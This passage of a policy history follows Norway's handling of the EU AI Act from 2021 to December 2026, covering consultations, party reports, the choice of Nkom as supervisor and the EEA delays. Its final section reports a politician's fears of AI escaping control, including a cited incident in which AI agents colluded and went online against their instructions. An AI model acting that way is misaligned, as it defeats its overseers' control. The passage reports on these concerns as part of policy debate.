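Business had different priorities, judging by what the tech associations said later. After a consultation on the Norwegian AI law, TEK Norge (formerly IKT-Norge) told Computer Weekly that it supported the AI Act in principle, provided that regulators put more effort into helping companies comply than into fining them. This later statement doesn't establish what the association told the ministry in 2021. Datatilsynet would agree that regulators should help companies, but it had insisted in its submission that companies remain accountable after receiving help. The two would probably disagree about how soon regulators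 should move from helping a company to fining it.

Forbrukerrådet was worried about what companies do with consumers' data, and in January 2020 it published *Out of Control*, a report on how apps collect personal data that others resell to advertisers. The government's report, *Data as a resource*, repeats that report's findings that data traders build a "digital twin" of each consumer, follow it across services and auction access to it. The AI Act proposal would have done little about this, because its ban on manipulation required physical or psychological harm and so did not protect consumers who only lost money. *Data as a resource* also warns that algorithms can show job and housing advertisements only to certain groups. The Commission's high-risk list covered recruitment, including job advertisements, but not housing advertisements. On both points a consumer advocate had reason to ask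 for more regulation than Datatilsynet did in its submission, which was mostly about who should enforce the rules and how they would fit with the GDPR.

### What Norway told the Commission in 2021

The Commission accepted comments on the AI Act proposal until 6 August 2021 and received 304. The ministry confirms in a memo on Europalov that Norway sent a national position, but doesn't describe its contents. Storesund and Eidissen write that the government reacted positively to the proposal in its initial position paper and considered it EEA-relevant. The Commission had not marked it as EEA-relevant.

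Wikborg Rein gave a more reserved account in December 2023, reporting that Norway thought it too early to say whether the proposal was acceptable. The two accounts are compatible, because "acceptable" is a formal verdict in Norway's handling of EU laws, separate from the verdict on relevance, and a government can like a proposal while it waits to see how the European Parliament and the member states amend it. Neither law firm discusses particular articles, so their accounts don't show whether Norway wanted a shorter high-risk list, or whether it took up Datatilsynet's request to supervise the law.

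*Data as a resource* gives a fuller account of Norway's reply on two other EU proposals from the same period, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms. Norway supported the initiative but warned against burdening small and medium-sized companies too heavily. It wanted stronger consumer rights and more attention to security and crime, and opposed any duty on platforms that might lead them to censor the news media. It also asked for universal design, so that people with disabilities can use the services. Helleland's side of the ministry thus supported a large EU initiative as a whole, with reservations on specific points. Norway's position on AI may well have followed the same pattern, although the concern for editorial media, for instance, has no obvious counterpart in a law on medical devices and recruitment software.

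### European rules or national ones

In March 2021 the government explained why Norway's small size was a reason to favour European rules, which Astrup had not done in 2019. It wrote in *Data as a resource* that EU cooperation "carries weight in negotiations with third countries and multinational corporations" and that measures in the EU's digital market affect Norwegian companies directly. It also thought many problems of the data economy needed international solutions.

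The market argument is the strongest of these. The Commission's proposal covered anyone who sold an AI system in the EU, wherever they were based, and providers outside the EU if people inside it used the system's output. If Norway had passed a separate law, Norwegian exporters would have had to follow both that law and the EU's. Abelia, another Norwegian tech association, later told Computer Weekly that it wanted Norwegian law to be as close to the EU's as possible for this reason.

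Common requirements for documentation and data quality would also make it easier to train AI tools on data from several countries. Norway has few patients with any given rare cancer, so a Norwegian developer may need foreign records to train a useful tool. The developer would still need a lawful basis for using them.

The objection is that Norway could comment on the AI Act but not vote on it, and would still have to adopt it. This mattered more because the text kept changing after Norway had sent its position. By autumn 2023 the hardest dispute was about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal had barely mentioned them. In November, according to Wikborg Rein, representatives of France, Germany and Italy objected to any regulation of these models. Norway had no seat in those negotiations and could hardly have covered the subject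 in its 2021 paper.

A vote would not have given Norway a veto, however, because member states adopt laws like this one by a qualified majority, which depends partly on population. Denmark, with about as many people as Norway, has a little over 1 per cent of the EU's population. But Denmark, unlike Norway, takes part when governments negotiate the wording. The Norwegian government hoped to make up for its absence from those negotiations by acting early and working with its neighbours. *Data as a resource* describes joint Nordic and Baltic suggestions to the Commission as a practical example of such cooperation. Denmark, Sweden and Finland can defend a shared position in the Council only while they agree on it.

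The case for European rules is also weaker for public services than for products. NAV doesn't sell its sick-leave model abroad, and a Norwegian on sick leave gains little if a Portuguese agency follows the same rules. Common minimum rights might still be worth having, but the argument for them doesn't depend on the single market. NAV's most pressing problem was the lack of a legal basis for training its model, which the Storting could provide without waiting for the EU.

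## Astrup in opposition and the AI Act's path into Norwegian law, 2021 to 2026

After the Solberg government left office in October 2021, Astrup sat in opposition in the Storting, and responsibility for the AI Act passed to the Støre government. His party returned to the subject two years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most voters.

### The Conservatives' 2023 report

In late 2023, the Conservative Party (Høyre) published *Neste steg for kunstig intelligens* ("Next steps for AI"), which draws on advice from an expert committee led by Paul Chaffey, a former state secretary. The committee included Linda Hofstad Helleland, Astrup's successor as digitalisation minister, and Bård Ludvig Thorheim, another Conservative in the Storting. Astrup is not listed as a member. The policies are the party's own, and it notes that individual committee members may not share them.

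The party wanted an assessment of how well the AI Act would serve Norwegian interests, and it wanted Norway to introduce the act as quickly as possible once the EU had finished it. The assessment could not have changed much, because Norway has to take an EU regulation as it stands. The party's proposal that Norway help write the technical standards was more useful. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and standards bodies then work out what "accurate" means for a particular kind of product. Norway's standards organisations are full members of the European ones, so Norwegian experts can vote there, although Norwegian ministers have no vote in the Council.

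The party thought that most uses of AI are harmless and that laws should normally be technology-neutral. It rejected a regime as strict as those for gene technology and nuclear material, because AI did not in itself raise as many ethical concerns. For the few uses where a failure could kill or badly injure people or do serious harm to society, it wanted to look into an approval scheme like the one for medicines. An independent body would test the system before release, and the company would then have limited liability. The party's example was the self-driving car, which might save lives overall, although people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a driver's.

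The comparison with medicines is weak because a car's software, unlike a pill, changes after approval. With every update, the original test covers less of what is on the road. Limited liability also does not settle who pays the injured. The party mentions compulsory checks on customers and liability insurance as another way to reduce risk, and insurance would at least help compensate them.

The party also addressed the question of responsibility that Astrup had raised in his 2020 foreword. One company may supply a large general-purpose model, a second may adapt it to a task, and a third may sell the result. The party expected these companies to settle responsibility among themselves in many cases. But if a mistake could be very costly, it expected the later companies to refuse the risk, leaving it with the first. The party was stricter about public bodies than the 2020 strategy had been.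 It held that when an automated decision significantly affects someone, the agency should be able to explain it, others should be able to check it, and a human being should hear any appeal. If the system can't produce an explanation, the person still has a right to one, and the agency has to find another solution.

The party proposed starting with an independent advisory council, modelled on the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board. The council might later become an algorithm regulator with legal powers. The party also wanted more expertise at Datatilsynet and the consumer and equality authorities, but thought one body should supervise algorithms so that companies would know whom to ask.

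### Nordic Day in Oslo

Astrup gave his own view at a seminar on AI and democracy in Oslo. The Storting, the University of Oslo and the Nordic Council of Ministers held the seminar to mark Nordic Day (23 March). Nordic Labour Journal's *AI* places it a few months after the Conservatives launched their plan, which would be early 2024.

Astrup wanted the AI Act implemented as effectively as possible and strongly supported cooperation with the Nordic countries and the rest of Europe. This went further than his position in November 2019, when he had asked for cooperation based on non-binding guidelines, although by 2024 the EU had nearly settled the question of binding rules. He still thought Nordic companies could lead in industrial uses of AI.

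But he warned that regulation could not remove every problem. When anyone anywhere can use the technology, he said, "we have a gigantic challenge". He thought it naive to assume that nobody would try to influence Nordic elections, since this had already happened elsewhere. A duty to label fake videos, for example, can be enforced against a Norwegian newspaper or political party, but hardly against a foreign intelligence service. In 2019 Astrup had mostly worried about ethics and privacy, where the harm usually comes from companies or agencies that a regulator can reach.

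Karianne Tung, the Labour minister of digitalisation and public governance, agreed with him on almost everything. She too wanted the AI Act in Norwegian law soon, so that Norwegian businesses could compete on equal terms with the rest of Europe, and she thought Norway's mostly technology-neutral laws were already well suited to AI. She emphasised the benefits of rules more than he did, arguing that companies innovate more easily when they know what the law allows.

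Petter Bae Brandtzæg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo who also works with SINTEF, was more sceptical. He wanted "good verification tools" rather than a lot of restrictions, and thought schools might teach AI and media literacy as a separate subject. Verification and regulation are less opposed than he suggested, because a tool that checks whether a picture is real works much better if the software that made the picture left a mark in the file, and the AI Act requires providers to leave one.

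### The adopted act and the EEA Agreement

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agreed on a text for the AI Act in December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force that August, with most of its duties to follow in stages.

Norway first had to decide whether the act belonged in the EEA Agreement. The Commission had not marked its 2021 proposal as EEA-relevant, but the Council did mark the version that the member states agreed to on 6 December 2022. In autumn 2023, a Norwegian government working group also concluded that the act was EEA-relevant. According to the ministry's memo on Europalov, by December 2024 the government also considered the act acceptable, having withheld judgment until then.

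The adopted text settles some doubts about the proposal. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, which probably excludes the older rule-based case systems in Norwegian agencies. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the requirements if it has no real influence on decisions, unless it profiles people. NAV's sick-leave model does profile people, because it predicts how long a particular person will be away. If the list covers the model, the caseworker's final say won't exempt it. The legislators also added a chapter on general-purpose models and raised the maximum fine to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

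The EEA Agreement doesn't cover police cooperation, criminal justice or border control, so the ministry expects the act's rules on law enforcement to fall outside the agreement. These rules presumably include the limits on live facial recognition by the police, one of the best-known prohibitions in the act. Norway could still adopt such limits through the Schengen cooperation or in its own law. The equality ombud, LDO (2025), wanted a general ban on identifying people remotely and in real time from their faces or other bodily features.

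The other part is the supervision of general-purpose models, which the Commission alone handles in the EU. Under procedural rules from July 2026, the Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to test it. In urgent cases where it sees a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before formally opening a case. Norway would be giving these powers to an institution it doesn't belong to, so the EEA decision needs special wording. In financial supervision, the EEA countries solved a similar problem by leaving the binding decisions to their own EFTA Surveillance Authority. In Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the ministry expects the new procedures to have little effect on Norwegian companies, since few or none of them make such models. Norwegians do use the models, so they have an interest in how well the Commission supervises them.

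### Nkom as supervisor, and the objections

The government chose its regulator before it published a draft law. In *Governance structure for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), DFØ, the state's agency for public management, had considered four candidates for the coordinating role: a new body, Datatilsynet, Digdir and the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), which regulates telecoms. In March 2025 Tung announced that Nkom would take the role. Other regulators would supervise AI in their own sectors, and Digdir would house KI-Norge ("AI Norway"), an advisory service with a sandbox for companies. In the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025), Tung said Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU" and aimed to have its own act in force from late summer 2026.

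The draft act, which would make the EU regulation apply as Norwegian law, went out for consultation on 30 June 2025. Nkom noted in its response that the ministry had asked in particular for comments on the division of work between Nkom and the other regulators, and on the ministry's view that the draft protected their independence well enough.

The tech industry was broadly content. TEK Norge's *Høringssvar* (2025) backs the purpose of the act and the choice of Nkom, and asks for the same timing as in the EU and no extra Norwegian requirements. Tung and the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth, had already defended the act as a way to give Norwegian firms the same rules as their competitors, but the government has not matched the EU's timing.

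Public bodies were more worried about the supervisors. In Nav's *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the welfare agency supports most of the proposal but fears that regulators in different sectors will interpret the same rules differently. The Conservatives had wanted a single algorithm regulator partly to avoid such uncertainty. To address it, the government gave Nkom the task of keeping practice uniform. LDO wanted Nkom to be more independent, while the ministry thought the draft made it independent enough. Nkom's independence matters because it will supervise public bodies while sitting under the ministry that promotes their use of AI.

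Datatilsynet submitted its consultation response on the proposed AI Act on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norwegian Data Protection Authority submitted consultation statement on proposed Act* (2025). Datatilsynet had argued in 2021 that data protection authorities should supervise the AI Act, but it had already lost that argument. A company that trains AI on personal data will have to deal with at least two regulators, Datatilsynet for the GDPR and Nkom or a sector authority for the AI Act.

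### Where the law stands in December 2026

The Norwegian timetable slipped by at least a year. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025) told Datatilsynet that the ministry planned to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2026. By August 2026 Tung was aiming for spring 2027, and said even this depended on negotiations with the EU over the EEA decision.

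The EU was meanwhile changing the act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, which cover uses such as sorting CVs and assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), from a trade association for leasing companies. The changes took effect on 27 July. They also add new prohibitions from 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian communications regulator explains in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The main dates in the EU are now these:

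| Rules in the AI Act | Original start in the EU | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| First prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

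None of these rules applies in Norway yet. On 12 November 2026 the ministry confirmed in its Europalov note that the AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement and that the Norwegian act had no fixed starting date. On 30 October Torgeir Micaelsen, Tung's successor, had opened a consultation on the EU's changes, which he said would give businesses simpler requirements and more chances to test new products. But *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the consultation paper attributes the delay to technical standards, guidance and national supervision all taking longer than planned.

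The EU's delay helps Norway catch up. If the Storting passes the act in 2027 and the EEA decision is in place, the high-risk rules could take effect in Norway and the EU on the same day. A developer of a cancer tool that counts as a medical device has until August 2028 to comply in any case. Norway is still behind on the rules that already apply in the EU. A company that sells a booking chatbot to Danish hospitals must now design it so that patients know they are dealing with a machine, but it can sell a chatbot without this feature in Norway.

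Tung told the news agency NTB that the delay did not leave AI unregulated, because privacy law, the penal code and the Copyright Act still applied (Digi.no, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, 2026). This is correct, and those laws would cover much of the harm people fear most, such as fraud with a cloned voice. But they mostly deal with what someone has done with a system or with personal data. They don't generally require a supplier of recruitment software to show that the software works properly before employers use it, as the high-risk rules are meant to.

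The government is also replacing the strategy Astrup began. Jørgenrud reported in October that the digitalisation minister wanted a new course because the technology was so powerful and moving so fast (*Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*, 2026). In November Micaelsen asked the public how ambitious Norway should be, and said widespread use of AI raised new questions of security, power and control (Rognsvåg, *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk*, 2026).

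### Thorheim on AI out of control

A brief search found nothing that Astrup has said about AI in 2025 or 2026, though it did not cover his work as the party's finance spokesman. His party colleague Thorheim has been outspoken. Thorheim's opinion article in Digi.no, *Norge bør ta initiativ til å stoppe ondsinnet KI* (21 September 2026), shows how far one Conservative has moved since the 2023 report, but it does not show what Astrup thinks.

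Thorheim wrote that AI could turn malicious, become aware of its own interests or escape control. He cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents had found one another, cooperated and got online against their instructions. He also feared that terrorists, criminals and states such as Iran might misuse the technology, and thought the risk would grow if AI sped up its own development.

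He proposed a binding international agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states and technology companies would let one another inspect their work. He also wanted them to develop an "anti-AI weapon" that could shut down a dangerous system quickly. He argued that states would have to take part because companies had no commercial reason to build one. He admitted the paradox that building it would require AI. He thought Norway should take the initiative because it had long worked on nuclear verification without having nuclear weapons.

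Thorheim overstates Norway's part in the treaty. He says Norway is responsible for verification, but the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out the inspections. Norway has led UN expert groups on how to verify disarmament, which is relevant experience but a smaller role.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to inspections. Inspectors can measure uranium and count warheads, but anyone who obtains a finished AI model can copy it in secret. Training the most advanced models is easier to monitor because it takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Thorheim asked for a data centre strategy, but his reasons were the power grid, emergency preparedness and Norway's own technology, and he didn't connect data centres with verification.

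Norway could not adopt an agreement of this kind through the EEA, which leaves foreign and security policy to each country. The AI Act also exempts military and national security uses. The government has begun to address the question nationally. On 13 November 2026 it announced a fast-working expert group on what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests, in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026).
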